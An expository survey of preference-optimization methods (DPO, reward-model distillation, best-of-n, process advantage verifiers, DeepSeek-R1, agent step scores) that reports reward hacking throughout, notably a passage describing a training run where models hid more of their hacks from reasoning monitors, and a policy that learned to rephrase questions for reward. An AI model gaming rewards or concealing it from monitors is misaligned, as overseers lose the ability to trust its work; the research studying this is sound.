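In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain two problems with this loss. One is that no finite gap minimizes it when each response appears in only one comparison. The loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes the policy to make the rejected response infinitely less likely than the chosen one, even when the two are nearly equal and only one rater compared them. The parameter β, which is supposed to keep the policy near the reference, affects how fast training approaches this result but doesn't prevent it.

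The other problem is that the loss depends only on a ratio. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 10% each, and let β = 0.5. A sensible new policy might give them 19% and 1%, for a loss of 0.21. A policy that gives them 1% and 0.001% has a loss of only 0.03, although it almost never produces the preferred response and puts the remaining 99% of its probability on responses that nobody compared.

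Fisch and colleagues show where the probability can go in a toy model that picks each word independently. In an example with a five-word vocabulary, the preferred sentence is "the cat sat quietly" and the rejected one is "the cat sat loudly". DPO raises the score of "quietly", lowers the score of "loudly" by the same amount, and leaves the other three words alone. Each four-word sentence starts with a probability of 0.16%. Once each of the two scores has moved by 3, the probability of the preferred sentence has fallen to 0.007%, and that of "quietly quietly quietly quietly" has risen to 57%. Real language models take account of word order and share parameters across many prompts, so the loss permits this kind of shift but doesn't always produce it. However, the probability of preferred responses does often fall in real DPO training.

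### Distilling a reward model into a policy

The proposed fix is to train an explicit reward model first and make the policy's implicit reward match it. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the distillation loss is

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β × log{ [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] / [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] } )²

If the reward gap is 2 and β = 0.5, the loss is zero when the logarithm equals 4. At that point, the policy has raised the odds of y₁ over y₂ by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, relative to the reference policy. Raising the odds further increases the loss, whereas DPO would keep raising them. The trainer can score all the responses once, before training, and can use pairs that nobody has labelled. The reward model can also be larger than the policy.

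Fisch and colleagues prove that this loss has the same solution as RLHF if it uses the true reward and the data cover every possible response. Distillation fixes only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so on a limited set of pairs both probabilities could still fall. An explicit reward model trains on the same loss as DPO, and its reward gaps stay moderate only because the trainer stops early or adds a penalty. Its advantage is that the trainer can inspect and correct it before any policy depends on it.

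Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an earlier alternative to DPO, also uses a squared loss but sets the same target gap, say one unit, for every pair. If b beats a and c beats b, IPO puts c two units above a. Adding a comparison in which c beats a should strengthen that conclusion, but it shrinks the gap to 4/3 because the target for that pair is also one unit. Distillation doesn't have this conflict because a reward model assigns a larger gap between a and c than between a and b or b and c.

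### Pessimism over several reward models

Since any one reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also propose using several plausible reward models and choosing the policy whose lowest score among them is highest. They score a policy by its improvement over the reference policy, which again removes arbitrary constants. A small set of reward models may not include a good one, but a very large set will penalize almost any change, so the policy stays where it started.

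Their theorem reduces this to finding the ideal policy for each reward model and taking the one closest to the reference policy. The theorem is wrong for a finite set of reward models. Suppose one model gives response a a reward of 1 and response b a reward of −1, and another does the opposite. If the reference policy chooses each response half the time, the best worst-case choice is to keep the reference policy, which has a value of 0. The theorem instead selects one of the two ideal policies. With β = 1, each of these chooses the response its reward model scores higher 88% of the time and has a worst-case value of about −1.1. The proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is valid if the set contains every weighted average of its members. A set made up of a single reward model and all the rewards within some distance of it meets this condition, so the single-model version of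 the method is unaffected.

Following the theorem, the practical algorithm trains the policy on each batch to match whichever reward model it already matches best, and adds a penalty of KL(π_ref, π). This KL divergence is the reverse of the one in RLHF. It becomes very large if the policy stops producing responses that the reference policy often gives, so it discourages the collapse seen in DPO. With several reward models, the method is probably better described as regularized distillation from a choice of teachers than as true worst-case optimization.

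To test it, Fisch and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries and deliberately biased the training data. They relabelled all the pairs with an "oracle", a reward model trained on human preferences, then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. The oracle tends to prefer longer summaries, so the hard cases are the training sets that favour short ones.

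When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat DPO and IPO by the oracle's scores, and the ensemble version was generally the best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Ordinary DPO with the KL penalty added didn't match distillation, so the distillation loss itself seems to matter.

The ensemble's success depends on how its members were trained. Fisch and colleagues trained the five reward models on subsets where the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often ended up matching a reward model that favoured long ones. This works well if the designer already knows that length is the problem, but it doesn't help with a bias nobody has noticed, such as the preference for lists in the earlier experiments. An ensemble of checkpoints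 from a single reward model's training run requires no such knowledge, but it brought no gain.

On the assistant task, without an artificial bias, the benefit over DPO was small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble version beat the starting policy in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO. Distillation from a single reward model reached 65.6%, so the ensemble added almost nothing. In direct comparisons, the ensemble version won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%; the rest were ties.

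### Data coverage, baselines and loss functions

DPO and IPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses and never sample from the policy during training. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse such methods as choices of a loss function, a baseline policy and any extra constraints. Because Swamy and colleagues had shown that DPO can miss the Minimax Winner, Agarwal and his coauthors use a more modest benchmark, the policy π* that minimizes the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, π* is the ideal RLHF policy.

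They assume that the trainer's class of policies includes π*. Up to constant factors, their bound on the KL divergence of the learned policy from π* is then

√(Cε/c) + exp(R) × Cε/c

Here ε is how far the learned policy's loss exceeds the minimum, c is the curvature of the loss, and R limits the size of the log-ratio gap between two responses. The coverage constant C compares errors on π*'s responses with errors on those in the data. If no response is more than ten times as likely under π* as in the data, C is at most 10. The same coverage problem arises in Agarwal's work on logged decisions.

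A squared loss might be safer because it curves equally everywhere, so overshooting the target always increases the loss. DPO's logistic loss becomes almost flat as the gap grows, so a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a huge difference between policies. However, the squared loss implies that the chance of preferring a response rises linearly with its reward lead, which is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

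Agarwal and colleagues checked this by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Policies trained with the logistic loss (DPO) peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. Those trained with the squared loss (IPO) improved about as fast and kept their quality. Both losses lowered the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, but the drop was far steeper under DPO. By the end, the average log-ratio gap was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. Using these as R makes exp(R) about 6 × 10³¹ for DPO and about 110 for IPO. At the DPO value, the theory no longer guarantees anything. This doesn't prove that the policy is bad, since the bound is only an upper limit, but the observed collapse is consistent with it.

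The baseline π_ref matters less. Some methods save computation by leaving it out and using the policy's raw probabilities. The benchmark policy then depends only on reward, not on how likely the text is under the reference model. Leaving out π_ref made the summaries slightly but consistently worse with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, it made them slightly better early on, but the versions with and without π_ref both collapsed later.

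Coverage may be the hardest of these problems to fix, because no loss function can recover information missing from the data. Before training starts, Agarwal and colleagues suggest choosing more carefully which responses to collect preferences on.

### Reward hacking in current models

Developers still look for reward hacking in their latest models. The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, which is much the same problem as reward hacking.

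Reading a model's written reasoning can help catch reward hacking because models often mention a shortcut before taking it. Google also describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reasoning affected the reward. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Language associated with hacking fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the true number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed about constant.

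## Choosing among samples and rewarding reasoning steps

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n responses, so a larger n raises the reward but also moves the output further from the reference policy. For years, researchers calculated this distance as

KL divergence = log n − (n−1)/n

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller.

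### How far best-of-n moves a policy

For a given prompt, arrange all possible responses along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest reward to highest, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. Picking a random point on the line is then the same as sampling from the reference policy. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the response at the rightmost one. All n points fall below t with probability tⁿ, so best-of-n returns a response that occupies the stretch from a to b with probability

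bⁿ − aⁿ

For example, suppose three responses have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns them 0.8%, 64.8% and 34.4% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while the formula gives 0.64.

The formula would be exact if there were infinitely many responses, each with negligible probability. The rightmost of the n points has density n·tⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log(n·tⁿ⁻¹) under that density is log n − (n−1)/n. In a real model, many points on the line belong to the same response. Merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence, so the true divergence is at most the value the formula gives.

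The gap can be large. For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. But if a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula grows without limit as n increases, so the gap does too.

The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to come up twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues tested prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the formula was already quite inaccurate at n = 20.

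The exact divergence is out of reach for a real language model, because it depends on the reward of every possible response. The proposed estimator needs only ε, the reference policy's probability for the response that best-of-n returned:

(1−ε)ⁿ × [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] × log{[1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] / ε}

This is the exact divergence for a model with one best response of probability ε and countless rare ones below it. The factor (1−ε)ⁿ is the chance that all n draws miss the best response. For n = 16, the estimator gives 0.69 if ε is one half and 1.84 if ε is one in a million, so it handles both cases above. It followed the true value closely in numerical tests, although a single estimate can be far off when a rare response is sometimes chosen. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but the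 conjecture held in tens of thousands of random trials.

Papers that used the old formula, including Coste and colleagues' work on ensembles, therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves from the reference model for a given reward, which made the method look slightly worse than it is.

A similar bound limits how often best-of-n beats a single response from the reference policy. The comparison involves n+1 draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94.1% for n = 16. Ties lower the win rate, which never exceeds 75% when there are two equally likely answers.

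Best-of-n achieves these wins while staying close to the reference policy. When every response is rare, a 94.1% win rate requires a divergence of at least 1.833 nats, and best-of-16 reaches it with 1.835. Sampling until a response reaches a set reward gives the same win rate with an average of 8.5 draws instead of 16, but its divergence is 2.14 nats. That method suits a developer who cares more about computation than about staying near the reference policy.

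### Why more samples can make answers worse

This bound uses the same reward to select the response and to determine which response wins, so a high win rate doesn't show that people would prefer the selected response. For n = 64 the bound is 98.5%. In the ensemble experiments of the previous section, best-of-64 with a single reward model had a win rate of 85.3% under a separate judge.

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives its top score to a bad response that the reference policy produces once in 1,000 samples. Best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, and best-of-8,192 returns it almost always. A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such failures. If a policy moves 10% of its probability onto a wrongly rewarded response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, the divergence is only 1.06 nats, less than the 1.84 of best-of-16.

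Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy is

C/n + √n × e

Here e is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses, and C is a coverage constant, which is large when the good policy's responses are rare under the reference policy. With C = 10 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it is about 1, which guarantees nothing. They also construct cases where the loss does grow like √n × e, so the growth isn't just the result of a loose bound.

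Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each response a weight of max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is the reward and λ makes the average weight 1. It then accepts sampled responses with probability proportional to their weights. If R is the highest possible reward, no response becomes more than roughly R/β times as likely as under the reference policy, however many samples it draws. For best-of-n, that limit is n, which grows with each extra sample. The weights come from replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which depends on squared probability ratios. In the one-in-a-million example, the χ² divergence is about 5,000.

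On grade-school maths problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with ordinary sampling. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, both methods raised accuracy, by 13.1% and 12.4% respectively. Huang and colleagues tuned β for their method but not n for best-of-n, which biases the comparison towards pessimism. Pessimism seems useful mainly as protection against a bad reward model.

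Another way to limit the damage is to find the best n and stop there. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimates the item's value. They state a theorem that, for any true reward, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This is false for some true rewards. For example, responses might be good if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the reward model's scores or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of a good response then rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45 and climbs above 99% by n = 5,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if quality turns only once as the reward model's score increases, which may be common. The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, looks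 for the turning point, but it requires some responses with known true rewards.

Block later took a more favourable view of best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate instead of average reward, and the reward model's quality by how often it ranks pairs correctly. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse. Best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large, so they propose a variant with a different penalty that provably doesn't.

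Which analysis applies depends on how severe failures can be. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as one loss each. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that accurate rankings don't guarantee a good average reward, so their result is less reassuring where rare failures are severe.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Best-of-n usually scores complete responses. For a maths problem, the scorer may be an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the final answer is correct. If a ten-step solution fails, its low score doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward model scores each step, which should make learning and search more efficient.

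Earlier researchers paid people to mark steps as correct or incorrect, but this is expensive. A cheaper method has a model complete the solution many times from each step and records how often it gets the right answer. This success rate is the step's value, Q^π. In reinforcement learning, these automated step rewards had improved accuracy by only 1–2% over outcome rewards. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), by Setlur, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, argues that value is the wrong thing to reward.

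They illustrate the problem with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, tries several next steps from each, and keeps the best results. In their example, the beam has room for two partial solutions. A step from the first lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the second raises its chance by 0.20. Suppose, for illustration, that the first falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. Keeping the first solution is reasonable, since its chance of success is still higher. But both places in the beam can go to continuations of the same idea, and the search then drops an approach that was improving quickly.

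Setlur and colleagues therefore add a reward for progress. Progress is how much a step changes the chance that a second policy, the prover μ, will finish the problem correctly. This is the advantage of the step under the prover, A^μ. The effective reward of a step is

Q^π + α × A^μ

where α sets the weight on progress. If the prover's chances change by the same −0.05 and +0.20, then with α = 1 the two steps score 0.50 and 0.60, and the helpful step ranks first. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict A^μ, so the search doesn't have to run the prover at every step.

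### Choosing the prover

Using the policy as its own prover adds no new information in training. Q^π equals the value of the current state plus A^π, and the state's value has no effect on the average policy gradient because it is the same for every step. Outcome rewards therefore already train on A^π, and adding α × A^π makes the update 1+α times larger without changing its direction.

A very weak prover almost always fails, and a very strong one can recover from almost any step, so hardly any step changes either prover's chance of success. The table shows this effect for provers that make K attempts with the base policy and succeed if any attempt is correct. In this example, a step raises the base policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%.

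| Attempts K | Prover's chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | +0.10 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | +0.25 |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | +0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the policy. The bound grows with how much A^μ varies among the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the steps that are good for the prover differ greatly from those that are good for the policy. The proof assumes exact values, natural policy gradient updates, and a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, as in Agarwal's earlier theory. The prover can be weaker than the policy, as long as the policy's choices affect how well the prover does.

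Rewarding a strong prover's value instead of its progress can fail badly. In one experiment, the trained policy learned only to rephrase the question and never solved it. Each rephrasing received a high reward because the strong prover could still succeed after it. An exact progress reward would give rephrasing about zero.

### The Gemma 2 experiments

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. They compared beam search guided by PAVs with best-of-n guided by an outcome reward model. Beam search with PAVs was over 8% more accurate. According to the abstract, it was 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, though the results section reports a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest. The efficiency figures cover the computation used when answering and exclude the many prover completions needed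 to train a PAV.

The choice of prover affected results largely as the theory predicts. With the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover making four attempts worked better than provers making two or 32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it served as its own.

They tested PAVs in reinforcement learning on the two smaller models. PAVs reached the accuracy of outcome-only training with 5 to 6 times fewer samples, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though the policies soon overtook it. Training with PAVs also preserved more variety. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model solved more problems than it had before reinforcement learning when trained with PAVs, but fewer when trained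 on outcomes alone. PAV training combined with beam search solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts.

These are strong results for small models on problems with a checkable answer, but they don't show that the reasoning is sound. A step earns reward for making the right final answer more likely, whether or not the step is correct. Setlur and colleagues deliberately allow this because trivial or even wrong steps may help a model find the answer. A developer who wants step rewards to keep the reasoning trustworthy would need to reward something else.

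### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping step rewards

Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much larger reasoning model without step rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an initial version, R1-Zero, was rewarded only for correct answers and for following the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

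The company gives three reasons for rejecting process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automated labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. A learned reward model is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. The company concedes that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but found their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

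These objections apply only partly to PAVs. Setlur and colleagues treat each line as a step, which works for maths but may not for other reasoning. PAVs don't require anyone to judge whether a step is correct, because their labels come from final answers. The hacking objection does apply, because a PAV is a learned model that the policy could exploit. But it applies equally to learned outcome rewards, which DeepSeek also avoided for reasoning. DeepSeek did use learned preference rewards for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

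If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, outcome rewards don't show which attempt came closest, because every answer earns the same accuracy reward. Step rewards could help most on such problems. They may also matter more when there is no automatic way to check the answer, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests for creative writing. The guide also claims that step rewards would have stopped R1 from learning to correct itself. That is speculation, and the greater variety under PAV training is some evidence against it.

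### Step scores for agents

PAVs are difficult to train for agents, meaning models that act through tools over many turns. Measuring progress requires many attempts from the same point, but an agent can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file to try again. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores from two existing models instead. One is the model after reinforcement learning, π*, and the other is its reference policy. The score, which they call progress advantage, is

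β × log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

The score has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. If training reached the optimum of the usual KL-penalized objective, the score equals the action's advantage under that objective, even when the environment responds unpredictably. Setlur and colleagues' finding that a policy's own advantages are redundant doesn't count against this, because the score is used to judge finished attempts, not to train the policy that produced them.

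Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight attempts on four agent benchmarks. Average success was 38.8% for a Gemma 4 model and 62.1% for a Qwen 3.5 model, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for a randomly chosen attempt. The gain over always taking the model's most likely action came entirely from an online shopping benchmark and an airline customer service one. On the other two, choosing by score did no better than this method, and sometimes worse. The researchers picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, although they report that a single fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

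The method depends on having the right reference policy, which developers seldom release. In a controlled test on the puzzle game Sokoban, the method picked a successful attempt for every starting position when it used the true reference. Using the public base model instead improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Oh and colleagues also concede that outsiders can hardly check whether a public model's training came close to the optimum.

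Even with the right reference, the score reflects the reward the developer used in training. If the model learned to exploit errors in that reward, responses that use the same exploits would probably score higher.
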